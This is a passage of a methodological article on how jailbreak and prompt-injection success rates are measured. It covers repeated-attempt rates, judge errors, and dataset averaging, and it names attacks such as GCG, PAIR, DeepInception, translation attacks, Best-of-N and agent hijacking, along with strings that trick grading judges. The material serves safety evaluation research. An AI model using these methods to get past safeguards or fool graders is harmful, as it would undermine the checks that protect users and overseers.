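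The rival method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string to append to the request. Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on each request, then generated one reply with the final string. GCG's success rate was 31%, and they concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

If all requests were equally hard, a one-attempt rate of 0.56% would give a best-of-392 rate of 89%. If difficulty varies, the one-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.56% to 89%, so the published figures don't show which attack is more likely to succeed on a single reply. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of the strings it produced during its 500 steps.

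To check whether the settings mattered, they sampled 49 replies with each of the 49 settings for each of the 100 requests from the original study. They also tried two higher temperatures. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% for every setting except those with the highest temperatures. The share of requests where at least one of 49 replies succeeded rose as the settings became more random.

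The explanation is that requests vary in difficulty. More randomness made success less likely on many requests but raised the chance from practically zero to a small positive number on others, so the average hardly changed. A request whose chance of success rises from 0% to 2% adds almost nothing to the one-attempt rate, but it has a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the one-attempt rate rose noticeably with temperature, so the settings themselves may matter more for some models.

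### Asking the same question again

If repetition alone raises the success rate, an attack given N attempts should have to succeed more often than the unmodified request does in N attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues applied this test to a large evaluation by Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 attempts per request, while the unmodified request, which served as the baseline, had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of 160 requests and the best jailbreak on 88%, plus or minus four points.

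Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as a success. Repetition alone did better than most of the other jailbreaks designed to get round the model's refusals, which had success rates below 60% on this model.

The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most replies. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and an outside user may not be able to set it. More seriously, many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities, and clearly would not have for two. Some of the apparent successes in both the published and the new results were therefore ordinary helpful replies. These problems make the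 exact gap between 83% and 88% hard to interpret, but the original baseline is still flawed because it had one attempt while the jailbreaks had about 50.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B Chat with 50 harmful requests. They used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a common program for running open models. With one reply per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. With 100 replies per request, the most detailed method, which uses a language model to rate how specific and convincing a reply is, found at least one success on 50% of requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. The other two methods gave 80% and 100%, partly because they count some replies that are useless to an attacker as successes, and each extra attempt is another chance for this mistake.

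If the requests are equally hard, a best-of-100 rate of 50% requires an average success rate of only 0.7% per attempt. At that rate, a test of one reply to each of 50 requests would find no successes about 70% of the time. The 0% and 50% results are therefore compatible, and the 0% would give an operator little reason for confidence if users can retry without limit. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesize that safety training makes harmful replies improbable without ruling them out. They leave this as a hypothesis because the best-of-100 rate doesn't measure the chance per reply and some of the successes may be scoring errors.

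### A reversed ranking and its several causes

The same study directly tests the effect of changing the number of attempts. It compares two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, using the same 50 requests. The first, DeepInception, places the request inside a fictional story. The second, rewriting, rephrases the request over several rounds, basing each version on the reply to the previous one.

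| Protocol | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% (one reply) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised | 66% (five replies) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

Rewriting leads by 32 points under the original protocol and trails by 50 under the revised one. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the protocols differ in more than the number of replies. The revised version of rewriting also has one starting point instead of five, which changes the rewordings it explores. Rewriting makes extra model calls to rephrase requests and check for refusals, so the attacks use different amounts of computation even when each gets five replies. The researchers ran each protocol once and don't claim that the results are statistically significant.

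The formula gives a rough idea of how much the number of attempts could explain. For DeepInception, five equally promising attempts per request would have raised the success rate from 32% to 85%. The actual rate of 66% suggests that some requests are much harder for this attack than others. For rewriting, five independent searches that each succeeded on 16% of requests would together succeed on at most 58%. The observed 64% is within the random variation expected with 50 requests, so going from five searches to one could account for nearly all of the fall.

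It is also hard to define a single attempt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that GCG's default settings require 256,000 forward passes (runs of the network over a piece of text) per request, after which the attacked model produces a single reply. PAIR, an attack in which one language model refines requests to another, needs up to 60 replies from the attacked model but only about 60,000 forward passes, excluding the judging. GCG therefore needs fewer replies than PAIR but more computation.

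Computation matters more to an attacker with a private copy of the model, and the number of replies matters more to someone attacking a commercial service. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate, because a comparison that matches neither is usually hard to interpret.

In Feng and colleagues' data, random alterations needed 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B, while Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests, needed 320.

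### "At least once" and "every time"

A best-of-N rate treats a case where one of 100 attempts succeeds the same as a case where all 100 succeed. A stricter rule counts a case only if all *k* attempts succeed. If attempts are independent, the expected rate under this rule is the average of *p(i)*^*k* over all cases, where *p(i)* is the probability that a single attempt on case *i* succeeds.

Three sets of cases with the same 20% one-attempt success rate can give very different results over ten attempts. If a case counts only when all ten attempts succeed, the rate is about 0.00001% when every case has a 20% chance of breaking per attempt, 0.005% when half the cases have a 40% chance and the rest never break, and 20% when a fifth of the cases always break and the rest never do. If a case counts when at least one attempt succeeds, the rates are 89%, 49.7% and 20%. Reporting both rates would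 let readers see whether the successes come from a few reliably broken cases or from luck spread over many.

Monteuuis and colleagues use the stricter rule, counting a success only if the judge labels the result harmful *k* times in a row. They tested four jailbreak methods on five open chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. For PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

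Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the judge's changing verdicts. With the judge's temperature at 0, the success rate was the same for *k* = 1 and *k* = 10 in every combination. The test therefore measures how consistently the judge labels a result as harmful, and provides little evidence about how consistently a jailbreak prompt produces harmful replies.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge's temperature. For Crescendo, an attack that builds up over a conversation, the "every time" rate at *k* = 10 was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. A noisy judge lowers this rate because a single "safe" verdict cancels a success, but the same noise raises the "at least once" rate.

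The paper gives its sample as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. If it ran 10 prompts five times each, every run would count for two percentage points, and the 96% and 80% for PAIR would represent 48 and 40 runs. The direction of the decline is fairly credible because it appears in every combination, but the exact sizes are not.

Which of the two rules to use should depend on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants one harmful reply, or wants one wrong answer accepted, needs to succeed only once. The attack needs to work nearly every time if the attacker has a single chance or sells it as dependable.

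An operator can also use the stricter rule as a simple defence, for example by running a judge three times and passing an answer only if the judge accepts it each time. A wrong answer that the judge accepts in 20% of runs then passes only 0.8% of the time. The defence also rejects more correct answers, since one that the judge accepts in 95% of runs passes only 86% of the time. It doesn't stop a wrong answer that the judge accepts in every run.

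### Official and laboratory figures by number of attempts

Some government and company reports now give attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. One is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. Agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, means hiding instructions in an email, file or website so that an AI agent carries them out while working on something else. CAISI tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the malicious task.

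CAISI found that the average attack success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every case had been equally easy to hijack, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%. Success rates also differed greatly between tasks, so neither average is a good guide to the risk of any particular task.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, contain similar figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, without additional safeguards. The last column extrapolates from the one-attempt rate, assuming all cases are equally hard.

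| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |

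For Claude Opus 4.5, the prediction based on the single-attempt rate of 4.7% is fairly close after ten attempts but far too high after 100, which would make sense if a substantial share of the cases were very hard to break. If the attempts used different attacks, the figures are any-of-K rates, and comparing them with a prediction that assumes equally difficult cases is only a rough guide.

Safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the rate against the same model was 0% after 200 attempts. This is much stronger evidence of robustness than 0% after one attempt, because even a 1% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in 87% of cases.

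Later models had much lower attack success rates. On a Gray Swan test, the rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Allowing more attempts can't lower this rate, so the ten-attempt rate for Opus 5 on that test would be at most 2.0%. Comparing this with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 would be fair only if the attacks and scenarios were the same.

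Comparing results between companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in mid-2026. Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, on a test of known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta's tests of its Llama models did not show how the attack success rate changes with repeated attempts.

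## When does a high attack success rate reflect the evaluator's own mistakes?

When an evaluator mistakes a chat model's harmless reply to an attack for a harmful one, the error makes the chat model look more vulnerable than it is. The attack success rate (ASR) counts both false and real successes, so a fragile evaluator can go unnoticed until someone reads the replies.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for security testing, describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were actually refusals, which the program's scorer counted as successes because they quoted the harmful phrase from the request.

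### How evaluator errors enter the rate

Let *α* be the real success rate. The evaluator recognises a certain share of the real successes, called its true-positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly counts a certain share of the failures, its false-success rate (FSR). With one attempt per request, the successes it counts come from both groups:

expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FSR × (1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look safer. In their example, both systems have a real success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. The expected ASR is nevertheless 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. The error rates in this table follow from those figures:

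| System | TPR | FSR | Judge accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On system A, the judge misses more real successes than it invents, and on system B it does the opposite.

The two errors cancel only when *α* = FSR / (FSR + 1 − TPR). *Agentic Security* puts the pattern-matching scorers that come with most testing programs at a TPR of roughly 0.9 and an FSR of roughly 0.3. With those values, the errors cancel at a real success rate of 75%, and the ASR is too high whenever the real rate is lower. If 5% of attempts really succeed, the measured ASR is 33%, and about six in seven of the counted successes are false.

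Evaluators make different errors on different models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight evaluators to 1,040 replies from two Llama models under the same attack. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found similar success rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2 (1.9% against 4.4%), while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less safe (7.7% against 3.5%). The other six evaluators put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

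The classifier missed 16 of the 26 attacks that succeeded against Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's replies. Keyword matching identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

### How repeated attempts collect false successes

Even rare evaluator errors can produce a high attack success rate (ASR) when one apparent success is enough to count a request as broken. Suppose an evaluator wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successes and its errors are independent. With 100 attempts per request, a model that never gives a harmful reply will have an ASR of about 87% (1 − 0.98^100).

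Suppose another model gives a harmful reply once in every thousand attempts. Over 100 attempts per request, it gives at least one harmful reply to 9.5% of requests, but its reported ASR is 88%. The evaluator's errors almost completely hide the difference between the two models.

The 87% depends on the errors being independent. If the evaluator misread only replies to the same 2% of requests, the harmless model's ASR would stay at 2%. Real evaluators probably fall in between, since some requests produce confusing replies more often than others.

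Some attacks also use a judge's scores to guide their search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes one, GCG-REINFORCE, which adjusts a string appended to the request until a judge rates the reply as harmful. It can improve its score by finding harmless replies that the judge misclassifies. Best-of-N (BoN), which randomly alters letters and capitalization, can produce such replies by chance because it makes up to 10,000 attempts per request.

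### A human check of apparent successes

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured these errors by running five attacks, including simply repeating the request, on four open models with 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled only those it counted as successes. They found 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies (22%) harmful, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's successes in this sample were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. The 22% fits its statement that replies became rarer with each step up the five-point harm scale.)

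The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled replies. For each pairing of attack and model, half the replies were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

A different threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge, another of the four, the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's replies ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG, where random guessing would give 0.5.

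The near-chance accuracy in these results applies only to the screened replies. The screening had removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept replies that had already convinced one judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 400 human-labelled replies that included refusals, and the classifier judged 88.3% of them correctly. The best of the six evaluators in that study, JADES, had a false-success rate of 5.8%.

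On Mu's second dataset, which has 330 replies and no refusals, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but its precision (the share of counted successes that are real) was only 64.7%. An evaluator can therefore do well on a typical mix of replies but poorly on the replies submitted as successful attacks, and those replies determine the ASR.

Correcting for precision can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, BoN had the highest ASR of all the attacks. It had the lowest after the researchers applied this correction:

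corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision

If an attack has a reported success rate of 90% but only 20% of its counted successes are real, the corrected rate is 18%. This correction assumes the judge's precision (the 20%) was measured on the same attack and the same kind of target, because a judge's precision can differ greatly between attacks.

It also treats each broken request as if it had only one apparent success. If a request has five, each with an independent 20% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 67%. BoN's last-place ranking therefore applies to a search that stops at the first apparent success, and may understate what the attack achieves if it continues.

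### When the evaluator misses real successes

The precision correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the real ones the evaluator missed. The 596 human-labelled replies in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, by Gao, show how much these misses matter. About 45% of the replies were harmful by majority vote of three people. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published precision and TPR.

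| Judge | Precision | TPR | Reported ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% | 3% |

The same replies produce an attack success rate (ASR) from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Multiplying each ASR by the judge's precision brings the classifier's figure close to the human one but moves Phi's further away. The product equals TPR × *α*, where TPR is the share of real successes the judge finds and *α* is the real success rate, so the correction recovers *α* only if the judge finds nearly all real successes.

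The low TPRs may not be typical of language-model judges. The three tested were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The replies also came from the set that HarmBench's creators had used to validate their own classifier.

Gao also attacked the judges by adding harmless text around harmful replies they had correctly flagged. Adding a single refusal sentence at the start changed between 39% and 88% of the language-model judges' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. The language-model judges could therefore rate a chat model as safe when it opens with a refusal and then complies. But an attack that used the classifier's internal parameters changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the altered replies that had fooled a judge and, after settling five disagreements, rated all 80 as still harmful.

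### Errors and differing definitions of success

Two evaluators can also disagree because they count different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B uses a written rubric to judge whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

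One of the attacks translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back into English. It succeeded in 96.0% of the 150 cases by keyword matching, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. That made it the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. The researchers read the 50 replies selected for one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 contained no refusal but only translated the request back into English, which doesn't help an attacker.

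DeepInception, the fictional-story attack, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under the rubric, so the rubric isn't always stricter. Without human labels for these replies, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the classifier missing harmful stories and how much from the rubric accepting useless ones. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't validated their rubric-based judge, and some of the attacks used the same model as the judge to write or select prompts.

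Small errors could also explain much of the spread in the same study's test without a jailbreak, which repeated each request 100 times. The ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. If the true ASR is 42%, as the researchers informally estimated, independently mistaking 1% of failed replies for successes would raise the measured ASR to 79%, and mistaking 4% would raise it to 99%.

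Commercial and open-source security tools have similar problems, because many rely on simple rules to score replies. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports an ASR for each. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and compared Garak's built-in evaluators, most of which are rule-based, with a judge based on Grok 4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

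Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference to find out whether Garak's evaluators or the Grok judge was right. Across the 22 categories, Garak's evaluators agreed with the reference 72% of the time and the Grok judge 89%. Garak's evaluators did better in four categories, so replacing all of them would make some results worse. The reference is also a language model, but it matched a person's labels on 93% of 200 replies. In ten of its 14 errors, it counted a failed attack as a success.

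### Voting among judges

A majority vote helps most when judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 10% of replies, the majority errs on 2.8%.

Judges often share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. On replies that all the other judges had misjudged, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual, falling to 17% in one case. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same.

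In a test by Erez and colleagues, a majority vote of three judges matched the reference 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for Grok 4.1, 85.3% for GPT-4o and 82.0% for Phi-4. The difference between the vote and the best judge is too small to matter, given the errors in the reference. Voting could still be useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best, since it beat two of the three.

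*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that superficial features of a reply can sway judges in opposite directions, and that choosing a panel's members with this in mind made the panel more robust. Judges that agree more with people aren't necessarily more robust, so agreement with people alone is a poor basis for selecting a panel.

Researchers can also score the same stored replies with several judges and check whether their conclusion holds. *0%, 45%, or 99%* found that a stricter judge lowered the success rates but never changed which of the study's two test conditions had the higher rate in a comparison. Each comparison used the same model and attack in both conditions, so the judge's errors were probably similar in both. The reversal that Wan and colleagues found came from comparing two different models.

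### Correcting the rate with labelled replies

If people label a sample of replies, researchers can estimate the evaluator's TPR and FSR and solve the expected-ASR formula for the real rate:

*α* = (ASR − FSR) / (TPR − FSR)

For the two systems in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, this correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, which is the true rate for both. Unlike the precision correction, it accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

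*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the labelled sample. Suppose an evaluator with a TPR of 0.9 and an FSR of 0.3 gives an ASR of 30% over a very large number of replies. The corrected rate is zero. If the error rates come from 200 labelled successes and 200 labelled failures, the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 10%. The interval widens as the TPR and FSR get closer together, because the formula divides by their difference.

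The labels used to estimate a judge's error rates must also come from replies by the model being scored. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that grade answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus its FSR was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores can make the worse model look better and produce a confidence interval that excludes the true value.

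Labelling each pairing of attack and model separately avoids this but is expensive. With five attacks and four models, 400 labels per pairing would come to 8,000, more than in all of *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Fiedler had better results in simulations with PPI++, which starts from the success rate in each model's human-labelled sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's scores differ between the sample and the full set. PPI++ still needs labels for each model.

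An audit should include replies that the evaluator counted as failures, because evaluators differ in which error they make more often. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reviewers checked equal numbers of counted successes and counted failures, and every error they found was a false success. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), false successes were rare in a sample of 600 labelled jailbreak attempts, but the evaluator missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Checking only the counted successes would not have revealed those misses.

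Human labels have errors too. A single person labelled most of the reference replies for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which acknowledges that this limits how accurate the evaluator can be. Scoring each system relative to the others cancels errors that affect all of them equally, but not errors that depend on the length or format of a system's replies.

The correction formula applies to single replies, not to repeated attempts. To correct a best-of-N rate, researchers need to check the replies that the search selected, because the false-success rate among those can be far higher than among all replies.

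### Dropping ambiguous cases

Researchers can also remove the requests on which judges make the most mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes ReliableBench, which keeps 41 of the study's 100 requests and raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a starting point the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of the improvement may be luck, since the researchers chose the requests with the highest measured accuracy and then reported accuracy on those same requests.

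A larger problem is that the ambiguous cases may contain most of the real successes. Wan and colleagues tested eight evaluators, which unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and unanimously accepted ten. The evaluators disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. Dropping those 112 replies would make the evaluators look nearly perfect, but the share of real successes would fall from 4.6% to 1.0%.

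It would be better to have people label the disputed replies. In this study, accepting the unanimous verdicts and labelling only the other 112 replies by hand would have given 49 successes, compared with 48 from labelling all 1,040. Someone would still need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

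## What does an average over datasets hide?

Researchers usually test an evaluator on several datasets and report one rate for all of them. They can pool the cases, or calculate a rate for each dataset and average the rates. Either result can hide a dataset on which the evaluator nearly always fails, and the choice of method can change which of two evaluators appears more robust.

### Pooling cases and averaging datasets

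Suppose dataset *d* has *n(d)* cases in the count and the attack succeeds on *x(d)* of them, so its rate is *r(d)* = *x(d)* / *n(d)*. With *D* datasets, the two summaries are:

pooled average = sum of all *x(d)* / sum of all *n(d)*

average of datasets = sum of all *r(d)* / *D*

Machine-learning papers often call them the micro-average and the macro-average.

In the twenty-answer example, the judge correctly rejected 14 answers from dataset A and two from dataset B before the attacks. Five of the 14 and both of the two flip under at least one of the three attacks. The pooled any-of-three rate is therefore 7/16, or 43.75%, while the mean of the two datasets' rates, 5/14 and 2/2, is 67.9%.

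Each B answer has a weight of 1/4 in the average over datasets, compared with 1/28 for each A answer. If B2 had resisted all three attacks, the pooled average would have fallen by about six points, to 37.5%, and the average over datasets by 25 points, to 42.9%.

Counting only the cases the judge first got right makes this imbalance worse. Dataset B was already small, and the judge had accepted half of its answers from the start, so those answers were excluded. With all twenty answers in the denominator, the two summaries would be much closer, at 35% and 40.6%. A dataset that is hard for a judge loses the most cases but keeps its full weight in the average over datasets.

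If a judge gets every case in a dataset wrong before the attack, its conditional rate for that dataset is undefined. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security classifier, skips datasets on which a metric is undefined. That is reasonable for one classifier, but if the same rule were applied to conditional rates, two judges' averages could cover different datasets.

### How pooling can reverse an ordering

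Suppose two judges each grade 100 wrong answers to easy questions and 100 wrong answers to hard ones, and then face the same attack. The table gives their conditional attack success rates.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Pooled average | Average of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9/90 = 10% | 45/90 = 50% | 54/180 = 30% | 30% |
| Y | 18/90 = 20% | 6/10 = 60% | 24/100 = 24% | 40% |

Judge X has the lower rate on both datasets but the higher pooled average, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens here because Y accepted 90 of the 100 hard wrong answers before the attack, so hard answers make up only a tenth of the answers counted in its average, compared with half of X's. Under attack, X still rejects 126 of the 200 wrong answers, while Y rejects only 76.

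The reversal can happen only because the mix of cases differs between the judges. When every judge's average gives each dataset the same weight, a judge with a lower rate on every dataset also has a lower average. The average over datasets therefore ranks X and Y correctly. However, Y's 60% comes from only ten answers, probably the easiest of the hard ones.

### Two judges with similar averages

Zhao and colleagues avoid this paradox because every judge in their study of answers without content sees the same 18,252 questions. Their overall figure is an average of datasets, and it makes Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and GPT-4o (14.6%) look similar. The false acceptance rates on each dataset, averaged over the ten responses, are very different:

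| Dataset | Questions | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 6,000 | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| NaturalReasoning | 5,000 | 2.6% | 20.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| MATH | 5,000 | 25.6% | 17.5% |
| AIME | 933 | 28.2% | 3.6% |

Claude fails mostly on the two harder mathematics datasets. GPT-4o is much better than Claude on AIME and much worse on GSM8K, so which judge is safer to use depends on the dataset, even within mathematics.

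Weighting these ten numbers differently changes the comparison. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of genomic models, averages within each task category before averaging across categories, so that a category with 30 tasks doesn't outweigh smaller ones. The third row below does the same with two categories, general questions and mathematics.

| Weighting | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five datasets | 12.4% | 14.6% |
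| Pooled over all questions | 9.7% | 15.5% |
| Average of the two categories | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Average of the three mathematics datasets | 19.5% | 14.2% |

GPT-4o's figure barely changes, while Claude's doubles between the second row and the last. If datasets have equal weight within each category, Claude has the lower rate as long as mathematics makes up less than about 72% of the questions.

Pooling also reverses the order of two other judges, Omni-Judge and GPT-4o. Omni-Judge has a slightly lower average over datasets (14.3% against 14.6%) but a higher pooled average (18.1% against 15.5%). It does badly on two large datasets, Multi-subject RLVR and MATH, and well on a small one, AIME.

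An overall average can also improve while some datasets get worse. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B reason before answering and took the majority verdict from five runs. Its average rate improved, falling from 66.8% to 50.9%, mostly because the rate on Multi-subject RLVR dropped from 51.4% to 5.3%. On GSM8K the rate rose from 87.6% to 95.5%, so the change made the judge worse for marking grade-school arithmetic.

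Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, lowered the average much further, to 11.6%. But the rate on NaturalReasoning was still 50.1%, compared with less than 5% on each of the other four datasets.

### An improvement that comes from one dataset

In the AdvJudge-Zero study, Li and colleagues trained two of their hardened versions of Omni-Judge on the same pool of 265 attack strings, sampled differently. The uniform recipe picks strings at random from the pool. The balanced recipe picks one of the nine classes, then a string from that class, so rare classes appear in training as often as common ones.

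The researchers tested both with the same 572 strings they used on the other hardened versions, and later with 3,954 strings from a second search. The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one string was falsely accepted.

| Test | Recipe | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No training | 2.0% | 23.3% | 62.3% | 34.0% | 30.4% |
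| First | Uniform | 2.3% | 14.7% | 40.3% | 71.7% | 32.3% |
| First | Balanced | 2.0% | 14.0% | 7.0% | 17.0% | 10.0% |
| Second | Uniform | 6% | 16% | 20% | 82% | 31% |
| Second | Balanced | 5% | 12% | 16% | 16% | 12.25% |

In the second test, the balanced recipe's average is 18.75 points lower. The differences on the four datasets are 1, 4, 4 and 66 points, so Multi-subject RLVR accounts for 88% of the improvement. On the three mathematics datasets, the balanced recipe averages 11%, compared with 14% for the other recipe. With 100 prompts per dataset, that is a difference of nine prompts out of 300, which could easily be chance.

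Li and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced recipe's benefit in this test comes from Multi-subject RLVR. In the first test, they had traced 99% of the uniform version's failures on that dataset to one family of strings, which was rare in the training pool. The balanced recipe fixed a serious weakness, but the fall from 31% to 12.25% doesn't show that the judge became much more robust on mathematics.

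In the first test, by contrast, the average hides large changes. Training with the uniform recipe reduced the rate by 22 points on GSM8K and by almost nine on MATH, but more than doubled it on Multi-subject RLVR, while the average rose only from 30.4% without training to 32.3%.

*Gate AI* reports both the pooled average and the average of the per-dataset results, and treats a large gap between them as a reason to look at the individual datasets. That check would find nothing here because each test used the same number of prompts from every dataset, which makes the two averages identical even when one dataset is at 82% and another at 6%.

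### Which results enter the summary

Instead of averaging, a paper can count how many results exceed a threshold, but the count doesn't show how far each result is from the threshold. Li and colleagues' headline count for their discovered strings is 22 of 24 pairings above 90%. That count treats a result of 93% the same as one of 100%, and it doesn't show that the two exceptions are 69.3% and 79.5%.

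The choice of threshold also affects the comparison with the ten hand-picked strings from the earlier study. The discovered strings exceed 90% in 22 pairings and exceed 80% in the same 22. The hand-picked strings exceed 90% in six pairings, all on GSM8K, but exceed 80% in twelve.

The 24 pairings cover only the six general-purpose judges. The discovered strings exceed 90% in three of the 16 pairings with specialised judges, so including those 16 would make the total 25 of 40. Leaving them out of the headline count is defensible because the strings came from searches on the general-purpose judges, but readers then can't infer anything about specialised judges from that count.

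A range can omit a dataset too. The paper's abstract gives a rate of 54% to 72% for the hand-picked strings, which matches their averages on AIME, MATH and Multi-subject RLVR. The range excludes GSM8K, where they average 96.5%, slightly above the discovered strings' 94.8%. The main text mentions the GSM8K result.

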